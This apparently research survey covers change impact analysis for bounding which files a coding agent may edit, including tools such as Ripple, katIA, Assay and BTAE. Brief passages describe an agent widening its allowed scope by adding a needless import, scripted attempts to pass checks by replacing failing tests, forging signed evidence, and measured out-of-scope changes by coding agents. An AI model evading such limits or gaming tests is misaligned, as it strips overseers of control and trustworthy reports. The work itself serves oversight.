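Dynamic analysis helps only if a test runs the seed, so that is the first thing to check. If one does, the run is worth recording, because an agent's harness usually runs the tests anyway and coverage bits add almost no time. Caprese's fuller recording took an average of 95 seconds per application, including the tests, and later predictions can reuse it. If no test runs the seed, the limit has to rely on static dependences and history.

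The age of a repository affects how far to trust its history. *The Case for Adaptive Change Recommendation* reports that short histories limit TARMAQ. But a project need not be old, since ROSE came close to its best precision and recall on Eclipse in less than a month. Old commits can also make predictions worse. ROSE's predictions for the GCC compiler worsened after a major release, which Zimmermann and colleagues attribute to outdated history. Giving recent commits more weight raised recall on Eclipse, which developers often restructured, from 24 to 28 percent for the longer lists of recommendations, but it made almost no difference on GCC. A renamed file's history begins again unless the miner connects the old name with the new one.

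Test runs need a separate recorder for each language. They are most useful in languages such as Python and JavaScript, where static analysis often cannot tell which function a call will run. Change history works the same way for any language and for files that are not code, so it may be the only source that covers everything in an old repository with several languages and few tests. In a new, well-tested Python service, test runs are the better choice for the code, but someone has to list the related documents by hand.

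## Combining the signals with a language model

Dependence searches, test runs and change history usually expand a seed the same way for every task. The task description helps find the seed but does not affect the expansion. A language model can read the description alongside the candidates these methods find and drop those the task does not involve.

### One seed, several tasks

In the shop, three different tasks could all start from the rounding function, to_cents in money.py.

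| Task | Other files that need an edit |
|---|---|
| Round half up | tests/test_invoice.py, docs/prices.md |
| Return the currency along with the amount | cart.py, invoice.py, tests/test_invoice.py |
| Make the rounding faster | none |

An analysis that receives only the seed must give the same answer for all three tasks. To avoid false alarms on any of them, it must permit all five files, so its precision is 3/5 on the first task, 4/5 on the second and 1/5 on the third. In a real project, a central function is the starting point for many more kinds of task, so precision falls further.

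*From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bug in Apache Ivy, a tool that fetches the libraries a Java program needs. Ivy crashed when modules in different configurations ruled out the same library. The developers' fix started in the function computeConflicts and also changed two other classes. No chain of calls leads from computeConflicts to the other functions they changed, and a dependence search returns several functions that needed no edit. The change history links the three files, which had changed together in eight earlier commits. But only one of those commits was confined to the three files, and the largest changed 282 files.

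### Blending text and dependences

The simplest way to combine two signals is a weighted average. Seedat (2026), in *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, scores each item by

$$\text{impact} = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)\,p$$

where $s$ is the similarity of its text to that of the changed item, and $p$ measures how strongly the dependence graph connects the two, with less weight for each extra hop. On an invented payment system with 13 items and five changes, the graph alone found 79 percent of the affected items at 93 percent precision. An equal blend found all of them at 45 percent precision. The example is too small to predict accuracy elsewhere, but it illustrates how the weight trades precision for recall.

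Athena, a tool from Yan, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis by Combining Transformers and Program Dependence Graphs*, blends the signals earlier. A neural network turns the code of each function into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar vectors. Athena then mixes in the vectors of neighbouring functions, meaning those that call the function, those it calls and those in the same class:

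$$m_i' = m_i + w \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, m_j$$

Here $m_i$ is the vector of function $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the number of links between functions $i$ and $j$, $d_i$ is the total number of links of function $i$, and $w$ is 0.5. A similar term adds the neighbours two steps away. Athena ranks all functions by how similar their new vectors are to the seed's.

Yan and colleagues tested Athena on Alexandria, their benchmark of 910 bug-fixing commits from 25 Java projects. Other researchers had separated the bug fixes from unrelated changes by hand. In 81 percent of the tests, the first ten functions on Athena's list included at least one that the developers had changed along with the seed. When the test covered only functions outside the seed's class, the share fell to 62 percent.

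Much of Athena's advantage comes from favouring the seed's own class. When Yan and colleagues dropped the graph and moved every function in that class closer to the seed, the overall results were slightly better than Athena's. Favouring the class does not help when limiting which files an agent can edit, because a Java class normally occupies one file and the limit already permits the seed's file. Athena also does not use the task description, so it would give the same ranking for all three of the shop's tasks.

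### How Ripple works

Yadavally and Nguyen's tool, Ripple, does use the task description. It starts from a bug report and a seed function, and works in six steps:

1. It finds the last 100 commits that changed the seed's file and collects every function they changed.
2. It adds the functions one call away from any of these, and all the other functions in the same classes.
3. It divides the candidates into clusters, so that a chain of calls or shared classes connects all the functions in a cluster.
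4. A language model reads the bug report and the seed's code, and writes a plan of the changes the fix will need.
5. A second model call receives the plan, the report's summary and one cluster, with a short description of each function in place of its code. It picks the functions to change.
6. Ripple repeats step 5 several times for each cluster, keeps only the functions that every answer includes, and merges the results for all clusters.

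If $I_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th of $K$ answers for cluster $i$, the prediction is

$$I = \bigcup_i \; \bigcap_{j=1}^{K} I_i^{(j)}$$

The first two steps favor recall, so they use no thresholds for support or confidence. On average, they discard 86 percent of a repository's functions and keep 77 percent of the needed ones. The repositories average about 3,100 functions, so roughly 400 candidates remain, at a precision of 6 percent. These are far too many for a tight limit on functions, but a model can read them one cluster at a time.

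Adding the plan raised precision from 15 to 28 percent and recall from 32 to 36 percent. The second model saw the report's summary in both cases, so the gain comes from working out the changes in advance.

### The signals compared on the same commits

Yadavally and Nguyen ran Ripple and four simpler methods on 100 commits from Alexandria. They counted a predicted function as correct if the developers had changed it in the same commit, so the results apply directly to limiting what an agent edits. For the file columns, they replaced each function with the file that contains it.

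| Method | Functions: precision | Functions: recall | Files: precision | Files: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change history | 4.9% | 17.1% | 21.1% | 43.2% |
| Dependences | 7.6% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 61.2% |
| Text similarity to the seed | 11.9% | 25.2% | 44.0% | 29.2% |
| Athena | 18.0% | 31.2% | 62.0% | 40.9% |
| Ripple with GPT-4o | 28.2% | 36.3% | 60.9% | 62.4% |

No method is accurate enough on its own to limit which functions an agent edits. Dependences identify more of the functions that need editing than any other method, but 12 of every 13 functions they permit need no edit. Ripple is almost four times as precise but misses nearly two thirds of the functions that need editing. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash made little difference.

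At the file level, Ripple matches the recall of plain dependences and permits far fewer unneeded files. Files are easier to get right than functions because a wrong function in the right file still counts as correct. Replacing a dependence search with Ripple would therefore do little to reduce false alarms, but it would limit the agent's edits much more tightly.

The file figures are probably too favourable, though. The seed's own file counts as a correct prediction whenever another function in it also changed, but a limit already permits edits to that file. At least 29 of the 100 commits changed only one file, so they had no other file to find. Recall for the remaining files, which cause the false alarms, must be lower than the recall in the table.

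The choice of commits also affects the results. Half of the sampled commits changed more than five functions, compared with 15 percent of those in the benchmark they came from. Ripple has higher precision on these large fixes than on small ones (40 against 16 percent) but lower recall (30 against 43 percent). Weighting the two groups by their frequency in the benchmark gives a function-level precision of about 20 percent and recall of about 41 percent.

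Some of the rival methods could do better than the table shows. The history method takes everything that changed alongside the seed in up to 100 commits, without the thresholds that tools such as ROSE use to remove weak links. Athena and text similarity produce ranked lists, which Yadavally and Nguyen cut to the length of Ripple's prediction. Longer lists would have had higher recall. None of the methods used test runs. The benchmark also leaves out changes to tests and documents, so a limit on an agent's edits needs other rules for these files.

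### Intersection or union

Ripple's last step can keep every function found in any answer, instead of only those found in all answers. The table shows how this affects the predicted functions.

| Fixes | Intersection: precision | Intersection: recall | Union: precision | Union: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five functions changed | 16.0% | 42.7% | 7.1% | 57.6% |
| More than five | 40.3% | 29.8% | 27.8% | 45.0% |
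| All 100 | 28.2% | 36.3% | 17.5% | 51.3% |

The union is the better choice for most limits, because its higher recall means fewer false alarms. The intersection gives a shorter list, which suits a developer who has to inspect every suggestion. Across all 100 commits, the intersection contains about 1.2 functions for every function that needed a change, and the union contains about 3.8. For a fix that changes ten functions besides the seed, the union would permit about 38 of the 3,100 functions in an average repository, which is still a tight limit.

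The 15-point gain in recall is larger than the gain of at most nine points from repeated answers when GPT-5.6 predicted files from the issue and a list of paths, possibly because Ripple's model chooses among many similar functions and its picks vary more. Still, the union misses about half of the needed functions. Even the full candidate set from the first two steps contained every needed function in only 46 percent of the large fixes. A limit on functions would therefore flag a correct run on most large fixes, however the answers are combined, so these predictions are safer as a limit on files.

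### Fixes that Ripple misses

In 31 of the 100 commits, Ripple found none of the other functions that the developers changed. Eighteen of these failures are harmless for a limit on files, because the fix stayed within one file, which the limit permits if the seed is right. The other 13 fixes changed several files, so a limit built from Ripple's prediction could flag edits that those fixes needed.

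About half of the 31 failures involved similar edits in places that do not depend on each other. One involved a bug report that Ivy sometimes left files open. The plan correctly suggested checking other code that reads such files. The developers removed the same kind of clean-up code from two parser classes, which share a parent class but do not call each other. Ripple did not find all of these places. It processes each cluster separately, so the model may never receive two such functions together.

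In 54 percent of the commits, at least one needed function had no dependence on the seed, and Ripple found only 17 percent of these functions. Text similarity and Athena did a little better on the fixes with repeated edits, with F1 scores of 11 and 13 percent, compared with zero for Ripple. Adding the functions most similar to the seed could therefore recover a few of the functions Ripple missed.

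Ordinary editing tools can find some repeated edits once the first one is made. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 38,000 commits in five languages and found that 54 percent contained groups of edits that such tools can connect, such as renaming a function and updating its uses, or changing several copies of the same code. The paper's system, TRACE, uses a trained model to decide when an edit belongs to such a group, then calls the matching tool to find the rest.

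Which tool to call depends on the purpose of the edit. In one commit that Liu and colleagues describe, a developer replaced the variable cap with maxChunkSize on one line to use a different value there. The developer still needed cap elsewhere, so although the edit looks like a renaming, a renaming tool would have wrongly changed every use of cap.

### Seeds chosen using the answer

Ripple's main results rely on seeds that a real tool could not choose. Alexandria does not record where a fix started, so Yadavally and Nguyen used the changed function with the most links to the other changed functions. Identifying that function requires knowing the finished fix. This choice also favours any method that follows dependences, because the search starts at the best-connected changed function.

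They tested three other ways to choose the seed:

| Seed | Needs the finished fix? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed function with the most links to the others | Yes | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Changed function that the bug report names, or a substitute | Yes | 21.5% | 46.2% | 22.0% |
| Function that a language model picks from the report | No | 24.9% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Function whose code best matches the report | No | 19.1% | 32.8% | 19.5% |

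With realistic seeds, F1 falls by four to six points, and the language model's seeds leave recall unchanged. The loss is probably small because Ripple collects so many candidates around the seed that a wrong seed near the right one often leads to the same candidates.

Results within the second row vary widely. F1 was 34 percent when the report named a function that the developers changed, 27 percent when it named only a class, and 13 percent when it named neither and the researchers picked one of the changed functions at random. A report with no names in it is therefore a reason to distrust the predicted limit, even if the seed is right.

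### Newer models

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash are all far behind current models, and the tests covered only bug fixes in Apache Software Foundation Java projects. In the closest follow-up, Stengg and colleagues tested a tool called katIA on 263 commits from these projects in 2026. They object to how Ripple chooses seeds, so they labelled them by hand. katIA collects the seeds' direct dependences and prompts a model to correct the list, using either one prompt or three agents that assess the evidence, revise the list and format it. The results below use the looser name matching and include the share of commits for which three runs gave identical answers.

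| Method | Precision | Recall | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dependences alone | 16.9% | 24.9% | – |
| One prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.1% | 22.9% | 22% |
| One prompt, Qwen3 Coder Plus | 36.4% | 32.3% | 42% |
| One prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 26.7% | 99.6% |
| Three agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 38.0% | 100% |

With three agents, katIA has much higher recall than the dependences because its model can add functions to the candidates, whereas Ripple's model can only select from them. A limit on what a coding agent edits should also allow such additions. katIA takes a median of only 11 seconds and 0.6 cents per commit.

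The differences in consistency matter when enforcing a limit. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the same task would usually get a different permitted set on each run, and a flag might disappear when the check is repeated. Taking the union of several answers reduces this problem, but adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer.

katIA's recall is about the same as Ripple's, though the two studies used different commits and different ways of matching names. The hand labels are uncertain as well. When three people labelled the same 100 commits, their sets of consequential edits overlapped by only 51 percent on average. They often disagreed about whether an edit was a seed or a consequence, which makes no difference to a limit because both need permission. They agreed more on which edits were unrelated to the bug, with an overlap of 67 percent.

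Stengg and colleagues also dropped the 117 of their 400 sampled commits that lacked either a seed or a consequential edit. Ripple's benchmark likewise excludes fixes that changed only one function. For such a fix, every function the analysis adds to the seed is unneeded, so precision would be lower in ordinary use than in either study.

A stronger model does not help much if it has poor access to the code. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) gave GPT-5 the names of the seeds and a web link to the repository. On 40 commits, its median precision and recall were both zero. Showing it the seed edits raised the upper-quartile F1 from 0.22 to 0.40, but the median F1 stayed at zero. GPT-5 had to read the project through web searches, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform with a local copy and ordinary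 search tools.

*FeatX* (2026) compares newer systems on 38 past commits. Its tool predicted the changed functions with 42 percent precision and 36 percent recall, for an F1 of 0.39. Claude Opus 4.5 reached an F1 of 0.27, and the agent in the Cursor editor found only 13 percent of the functions. The sample is small, but the results suggest that predicting which functions will change remained hard for models released well after GPT-4o.

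Files are a more realistic target. Without a seed, the exploring agents that Fattha and colleagues tested reached F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.75 for files, while Ripple scored 0.55 with one. The two studies used different languages, projects and averaging methods, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it is wide enough to make an exploring agent the better starting point for a new limit. Ripple's first two steps can then supply candidates that the agent missed, and the agent can check each one against the task before the limit permits it. Nobody has measured how many false alarms this combination would prevent.

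## How impact estimates behave on large codebases

In a repository with thousands of files, a dependence search from one seed may return a single file, while a search from another may return almost all of them. Most of the difference comes from a few modules that nearly all the others use. Cycles between modules make the results larger, as does coarse analysis. Large companies accept coarse analysis because finer methods are too slow or do not support all of their languages.

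### Reach

A module is a group of files that an analysis treats as one unit, often a directory. The reach of a change is the set of changed modules together with every module that depends on them, directly or through others. For a set of changed modules $\Delta$,

$$R(\Delta) = \{\, m : m \to^* d \text{ for some } d \in \Delta \,\}$$

where $\to^*$ again stands for a chain of zero or more imports. The forward search from money.py collected the same kind of set, with single files as the modules. Many sources call it the blast radius.

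*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) computes the reach of every module in five open-source web frameworks. The paper's tool, also called Assay, uses reach to decide how much checking a change needs before it can be merged. The table gives the median and the 90th percentile, in modules and as a share of all modules.

| Repository | Language | Files | Modules | Median reach | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
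| FastAPI | Python | 1,142 | 195 | 1 (0.5%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Axum | Rust | 305 | 90 | 1 (1.1%) | 82 (91.1%) |
| Express | JavaScript | 141 | 35 | 2 (5.7%) | 3 (8.6%) |
| Flask | Python | 83 | 16 | 1 (6.2%) | 14 (87.5%) |
| Gin | Go | 98 | 7 | 4 (57.1%) | 5 (71.4%) |

In FastAPI, Axum and Flask, the estimated impact of editing the median module is limited to that module, because no other module imports it. An agent restricted to such a module and its dependents can therefore edit only one module. But for a tenth of Axum's modules, the estimate includes at least 82 of the project's 90 modules. FastAPI has too few modules with such a wide impact to affect its 90th percentile, but the estimate for an edit to its core package includes 177 of its 195 modules.

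The medians count every module once, however often developers edit it, so they make reach look smaller than it is in practice. Most of FastAPI's modules are documentation examples, but in the 90 days before the measurement, developers changed the core package in 38 commits, more than twice as many as any other module. An agent working on FastAPI would probably spend much of its time in the core package, which has the widest reach.

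Reach also grows quickly when a change has several starting points. Tiwari and colleagues drew random sets of four modules and computed how much of the repository each set reached. The average was 8 percent in FastAPI and 17 percent in Express, but 66 percent in Axum, 67 percent in Flask and 82 percent in Gin. Assay puts 24 of Axum's modules in its strictest category, and a random set of four has a 72 percent chance of including at least one. If a predictor returns four starting points and one is a hub included by mistake, the limit will permit edits to nearly everything.

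### What counts as a module

Assay treats each directory as a module, so an edit to one file counts as a change to everything in its directory. In the shop, if each file is a module, an edit to auth.py reaches only auth.py and api.py. If each directory is a module, the six main source files form one module and the test depends on it, so the same edit reaches seven of the eight files. A limit based on directories would therefore let an agent fixing the logins also change the rounding code.

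Gin shows the same effect. Its 98 files form only seven modules, an average of 14 files each. Any change to Gin therefore reaches at least one module in seven, or 14 percent, while the minimum in FastAPI is 0.5 percent. Part of the gap between the two medians comes from this difference in the number of modules. Tiwari and colleagues warn that large directories inflate reach, and they suggest computing it for files instead. A file-level graph would probably make Gin look less tangled, though they did not measure by how much.

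### Hubs, cycles and clusters

A single import can give several modules a much larger reach. Suppose a programmer makes money.py import report.py so that each rounding adds one to a counter in the sales report. Since report.py imports invoice.py and invoice.py imports money.py, the three files now form a cycle. An edit to report.py, which used to reach only that file, now reaches the cycle and everything that depends on it, which is six of the eight files.

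Functions form groups called dependence clusters. In *Empirical Investigation of SEA-Based Dependence Cluster Properties* (2014), Beszédes, Schrettner and colleagues put two functions in the same cluster if their impact sets are identical. A function's impact set contains every function that could run after any part of it. This is a static version of the execute-after sequences that dynamic analysis records. The researchers judged 13 of 29 C programs to be highly clustered, 11 moderately and 5 barely. In gnubg, a backgammon program with 1,592 functions, one cluster covers almost the whole program.

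Size alone does not produce clusters. Beszédes and colleagues also analysed two systems of more than a million lines each, and found few clusters in the GCC compiler but three large ones in the browser engine WebKit. They suggest that the difference comes from the systems' design. GCC's optimisation steps are fairly isolated from one another, while several hundred of WebKit's functions call each other recursively to draw a page.

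The WebKit study also compared impact sets with real edits. The researchers found 240 cases in which one change made a test fail and a later change repaired it. On average, the impact set of the faulty change contained 84 percent of the functions edited in the repair. But the sets averaged 17,203 functions, or 19 percent of the code they analysed. A limit made from these sets would let an agent edit all of those functions and would still leave out about one needed function in six. The 84 percent probably overstates how well impact sets predict the edits a repair needs, because a repair often edits the same functions as the faulty change, and the impact set always includes those.

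Leaving hubs out of the search helped only a little. Identifying exactly which functions hold WebKit's clusters together would have taken about 70 years of computation, so Beszédes and colleagues used the number of outgoing calls as a substitute and ignored the 256 functions with the most. The impact sets shrank by 12 percent, to roughly 15,000 functions, and the share of repaired functions they contained fell from 84 to 78 percent. In more than three quarters of cases, the smaller set contained as many of the repaired functions as before. Ignoring hubs is therefore fairly safe, but in a program as clustered as WebKit, the impact sets are still too large to limit edits tightly.

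There is some dispute about how many reported large clusters are real. Hamilton (2013) applied the definitions from earlier studies and concluded that over 75 percent of the large clusters those studies found were not true ones. This matters more for restructuring a program than for limiting an agent's edits, because a limit uses the impact set of each seed and works the same way whether or not other functions share that set.

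### Choosing tests at Google and Facebook

The largest companies use impact analysis to choose which tests to run after a change, a practice known as regression test selection. In 2011, Google described a system that finds every test a change affects, directly or through other code, and runs only those. Each package has a build file that lists the other packages it needs, and the system follows these links backwards from a changed file to the tests. Build files have the same form for every programming language, so one dependence graph covers the whole codebase.

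*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao et al., 2017) examined one month of results from Google's continuous testing system in 2016. More than 500,000 changes affected over 5.5 million test targets, each of which may be a single test or a whole suite. The largest set affected by a single change had 1.6 million targets. Testing every change separately had become impractical because the work grew with the number of changes multiplied by the number of tests, and both were rising. Google tested changes in batches instead, and developers sometimes waited up to nine hours for a result.

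Only 63,000 of the 5.5 million targets that the graph selected failed even once that month, so about 99 percent of them were of no use for finding faults. The changes may still have affected those targets, since a test can run changed code and still pass.

Memon and colleagues then looked at distance, the smallest number of dependence links between a test and a changed file. Some tests were more than 40 links away, but those further than 10 hardly ever broke. In a simulation, running only the tests within 10 links saved 42 percent of the computing resources, and a cut-off of 6 links saved 55 percent. Neither cut-off missed a breakage or repair. The result for 6 links is surprising because most breakages in the main data were between 5 and 10 links away, so 10 is the safer choice. Memon and colleagues don't expect the number to hold at other companies. A limit of 10 links would probably exclude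 nothing in a small repository such as the shop, where the longest chain of imports has three links.

Leong, Singh and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing Transition-based Test Selection Algorithms at Google* that the resources needed to run every affected test remained a problem. Google's later research treats distance in the build graph as one signal among several. *What Breaks Google* found that this distance and the words in a change's description both predicted fairly well which changes would break something.

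Facebook, now Meta, trained a model to choose among the tests that its build graph selected. According to Facebook's *Predictive test selection*, the graph alone would select as many as a quarter of all tests for an average change to mobile code. Facebook's products depend on shared components, which use a small set of low-level libraries, so when one of these libraries changes, the graph selects the tests of every product that depends on it.

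Facebook's system works in three steps:

1. It collects every test that depends on a changed file, using the build graph.
2. A set of decision trees, trained on past changes and their test results, estimates the chance that each of these tests will fail.
3. The system runs the tests with the highest estimates.

According to *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025), the inputs to Facebook's model include a test's past results, how often files change, how many people have worked on them, and the distance between the changed files and the test. Some tests fail at random, so Facebook reran failed tests when collecting the training data to avoid teaching the model to predict these random failures.

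In production, Facebook's test selection system ran a third of the tests that the dependency graph selected and doubled the efficiency of the testing infrastructure. It caught more than 99.9 percent of faulty changes. The system never considers tests that the graph leaves out, so it can miss faults that only those tests would reveal, and a better model would not fix this. Facebook can accept some misses at this stage because it tests all code exhaustively before releasing it.

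A model trained on past commits could limit edits in a similar way, by picking out the files that need an edit from everything within reach. Facebook's 99.9 percent would not apply to it, because Facebook's system succeeds if it runs at least one failing test for a faulty change, while a limit has to include every file the task needs. Accuracy on individual tests is a closer comparison, and Facebook required only that the model predict more than 95 percent of those outcomes correctly. Facebook also had a vast supply of test results to train on, and most projects have far fewer commits.

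Neither company relied on coverage data, which records the code each test runs. Google could not collect it across its whole codebase quickly enough, had no tool that gave comparable results for all of its languages, and expected the data to go out of date almost immediately. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) also leaves coverage out of its model, because collecting it makes the system much harder to set up. Collecting coverage is easier for an agent's harness, which only needs data for the few tests it runs for one task.

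### The cost of building and updating the graph

An hour-old dependency graph may already be wrong in a busy repository. Developers at Google committed a change every second on average, and a coding agent alters the graph whenever it adds an import or moves a function. How often a harness can rebuild the graph depends mainly on how detailed the graph is.

In *BTAE*, Yang and Li (2026) describe a tool that keeps a graph of a project's files, symbols and design documents and uses it to control what agents may do. The table compares its build times with Assay's and with those that Musco and colleagues measured for Java call graphs.

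| What the graph connects | Code analysed | Full build | Update after a small edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directories | FastAPI, 113,579 lines (Tiwari and colleagues) | 0.51 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| Files, with some symbols and documents | BTAE's own code, 7,338 lines (Yang and Li) | 0.13 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| Functions | Ten Java projects (Musco and colleagues) | up to 11 seconds | – |
| Statements | Java projects in the same study | 16 minutes to over 40 hours | – |

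The projects and computers differ, so only the large gaps mean much. Directory and file graphs are fast enough to rebuild after every edit, whereas call graphs are fast enough to rebuild only once per run. Statement-level analysis takes so much computation that it has also held back research on clusters. Before the work of Beszédes and colleagues, searches for the statements that hold clusters together had stopped at programs of about 66,000 lines. By analyzing functions instead of statements, they could search programs roughly ten times larger than those in earlier studies, though still not WebKit.

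Finer analysis is also harder to update. A file's imports are in its own text, so after an edit the tool only has to read that file again. Both Assay and BTAE detect which files have changed, parse only those, and keep the results for the rest. Yang and Li argue that their updated graph is always identical to one built from scratch, and their tool abandons a build if a file changes during it. In a call graph, by contrast, a new subclass in one file can change which method a call in another file runs. In a statement graph, an edit to a low-level function can change the shortcut edges at every call that leads to it.

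These file-level tools gain speed by giving up some accuracy. Assay parses Python but uses simple text patterns to find imports in other languages. It misses dynamic imports and generated code, so a module's true reach may be larger than the figures above. BTAE marks dynamic imports as blind spots. A project can set BTAE to block any change whose imports it cannot resolve, but with this setting it rejected all 15 uses of Python's standard lazy loading in the test.

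Updating the dependency graph can also loosen the limit on edits. If an agent needlessly adds an import of money.py to auth.py, then auth.py becomes a dependent of money.py, and a harness that recalculated the permitted set from the new graph would allow the edit. The harness should therefore check a run's edits against the graph from before the run and use the updated graph only for other purposes, such as choosing tests.

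### Rules for central modules

In four of the five frameworks, most modules have few enough dependents to serve as a limit. But a hub's dependents make up nearly the whole repository, so the limit would flag almost nothing. A builder can find the hubs in advance by computing every module's reach and choosing a cut-off. A percentage alone is not enough, because a cut-off of 10 percent would class every module in Gin as a hub. Assay avoids this by applying its percentages only when the reach also exceeds a minimum number of modules.

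Hubs also cause trouble when they are not the seed. In FastAPI, 171 modules import the core package directly, so a backward search from any of them would permit edits to the core package, whatever the task. It is safer to leave hubs out of the permitted set unless the predictor names them, and to stop the search from passing through them. This will sometimes cause a false alarm, as it would have in JHotDraw, where one needed class was reachable only through a shared utility class.

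When the task does require an edit to a hub, another rule has to replace the limit, such as a review of every edit. Assay's rules are a detailed example. It first gives each module $m$ a risk score:

$$r(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(1, \tfrac{c(m)}{20}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(1, \tfrac{u(m)}{10}\right)$$

Here $c(m)$ is the number of commits that changed module $m$ in the last 90 days, and $u(m)$ is the number of modules that import it directly. FastAPI's core package, with 38 commits and 171 importers, gets the maximum score of 1. Its tests directory, with 18 commits and 41 importers, gets 0.95.

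The size of a change's reach and the highest risk score within it determine which of four levels of evidence the change needs.

| Level | Evidence required before merging | Modules in FastAPI | Modules in Axum | Modules in Gin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passing tests for the changed modules | 149 | 66 | 1 |
| 1 | Passing tests for everything within reach | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Also a style check, a scan for passwords and a critical review | 0 | 0 | 1 |
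| 3 | Also a person's approval | 8 | 24 | 4 |

Assay ties each piece of evidence to a hash, a short string computed from the contents of the module and everything it depends on. If any of that code changes, the hash changes and the evidence expires. Hashing only the module would be simpler, but it would have missed between 23 and 68 percent of the outdated evidence after edits to four randomly chosen modules.

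Before a merge, a program checks that the required evidence exists, is up to date, and has been approved by someone other than its supplier. The check also fails if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person has approved the reduction. The program uses no language model, so an agent cannot get a change passed by persuasion. It does not measure the quality of the tests, and an agent that obtained the key for signing evidence could forge the records.

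Tiwari and colleagues tried the check on 12 scripted scenarios in a small Python project. It allowed the three honest ones and blocked the nine that broke the rules. In one of the nine, the script broke the code, replaced the failing test with a placeholder and got approval from a careless reviewer, but the check detected that fewer tests had run. The same people designed the tricks and the defences, and none of the paper's experiments involved a language model. The results therefore show that the rules work as written on these cases, but not how a real agent would respond to them.

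Before the agent starts, Assay also gives it a summary of about 600 tokens that lists the hubs, the reach of the current change and the evidence it will need. Assay does not restrict which files the agent edits, so a project could use it alongside a limit on edits. BTAE does both, using reach to set a minimum risk level that the agent cannot lower and to mark some paths as protected.

How much time it takes to review every edit to a hub depends on how often people and agents change it. FastAPI's core package had 38 commits in 90 days, or about one every two and a half days, which a maintainer could review. In Axum, 24 of the 90 modules need a person's approval, and a team running many agents there could soon have more edits waiting than it can review.

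## Setting the limit by replaying past changes

Before anyone relies on a limit, a builder can test it with little effort on the project's merged changes. Each change pairs a task with a reference patch, so the builder can compute which code the limit would let an agent edit for that task and check whether it would have flagged any of the developers' own edits. Agents do not edit exactly as developers do, so the second test is to run the limit on live agents, recording what it flags without blocking their edits.

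### The replay procedure

A replay has five steps:

1. Collect recent merged changes that began with a written task, and keep the text as its author first wrote it.
2. For each task, restore the repository to the commit just before the fix.
3. Compute the permitted set from the task text and the restored repository, using the same predictor, searches and rules as the live limit.
4. Count the needed files outside the permitted set and the unneeded files inside it.
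5. Adjust the limit and repeat steps 3 and 4. Then measure the final version once, on tasks that played no part in the adjustments.

Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, treat F1 and exact match as the right measures when a list of files restricts an agent. Exact match is too strict for a limit, because an extra file in the list causes no false alarm. It is better to report the share of tasks for which the permitted set contains every needed file, along with the average size of that set.

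Tuning for F1 can make a limit worse. Fattha and colleagues raised LocAgent's F1 from 0.540 to 0.586 by keeping only the first three files on its list, but shortening a list can't add needed files and may drop some. Their way of choosing the cut-off is still worth copying. For each group of issues, they used the length that worked best on the other groups, so they never tuned it on the issues they were scoring.

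For step 2, Sun and colleagues use one snapshot of the repository for every task merged after the snapshot. Fattha and colleagues restore the code separately for each fix. Restoring the code each time takes more work, but it matches how the limit works in live use, where it always runs on current code.

The precision of the measured false-alarm rate also depends on the number of tasks. With 105 tasks, a rate near 50 percent is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, a builder needs about 60 tasks in a row without a false alarm.

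### How many flags are right

Codex's lists missed at least one needed source file for 55 of Fattha and colleagues' 105 issues, so a limit made from those lists would flag 52 percent of runs that reproduced the developers' patches. Suppose a team makes 1,000 runs, 100 of them exceed their scope, and the limit catches 90 of those 100. The 100 and the 90 are assumptions, and nobody has measured what share of such runs a limit catches. If the 52 percent rate applied to the other 900 runs, they would produce about 471 false alarms, so only 90 of the 561 flags, or 16 percent, would be correct.

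In general, if a share $b$ of runs exceed their scope, the limit catches a share $c$ of those, and it flags a share $a$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)\,a}$$

Catching all 100 excess runs would raise the share of correct flags only from 16 to 18 percent. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more. If the limit covered the needed set on 90 percent of tasks, it would produce 90 false alarms, and half its flags would be correct. For 90 percent of its flags to be correct, it would have to cover the needed set on about 99 percent of tasks.

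The result also depends on how often runs exceed their scope. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) restates Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that a detector of computer intrusions needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. Intrusions are rare, so false alarms on even a small share of harmless events outnumber them. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs exceeded their scope, fewer than 2 percent of the limit's flags would be right.

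How people write tasks can change this base rate. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three agents 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The requests were deliberately vague about which objects the agent could change. Out-of-scope changes occurred in 10 percent of the tasks with Claude Code, 19 percent with Qwen Code and 42 percent with Codex. With the scope stated in each request, the agents made no out-of-scope changes in 384 reruns. A team that writes precise tasks will have fewer out-of-scope changes to catch, so a larger share of its flags will be false alarms.

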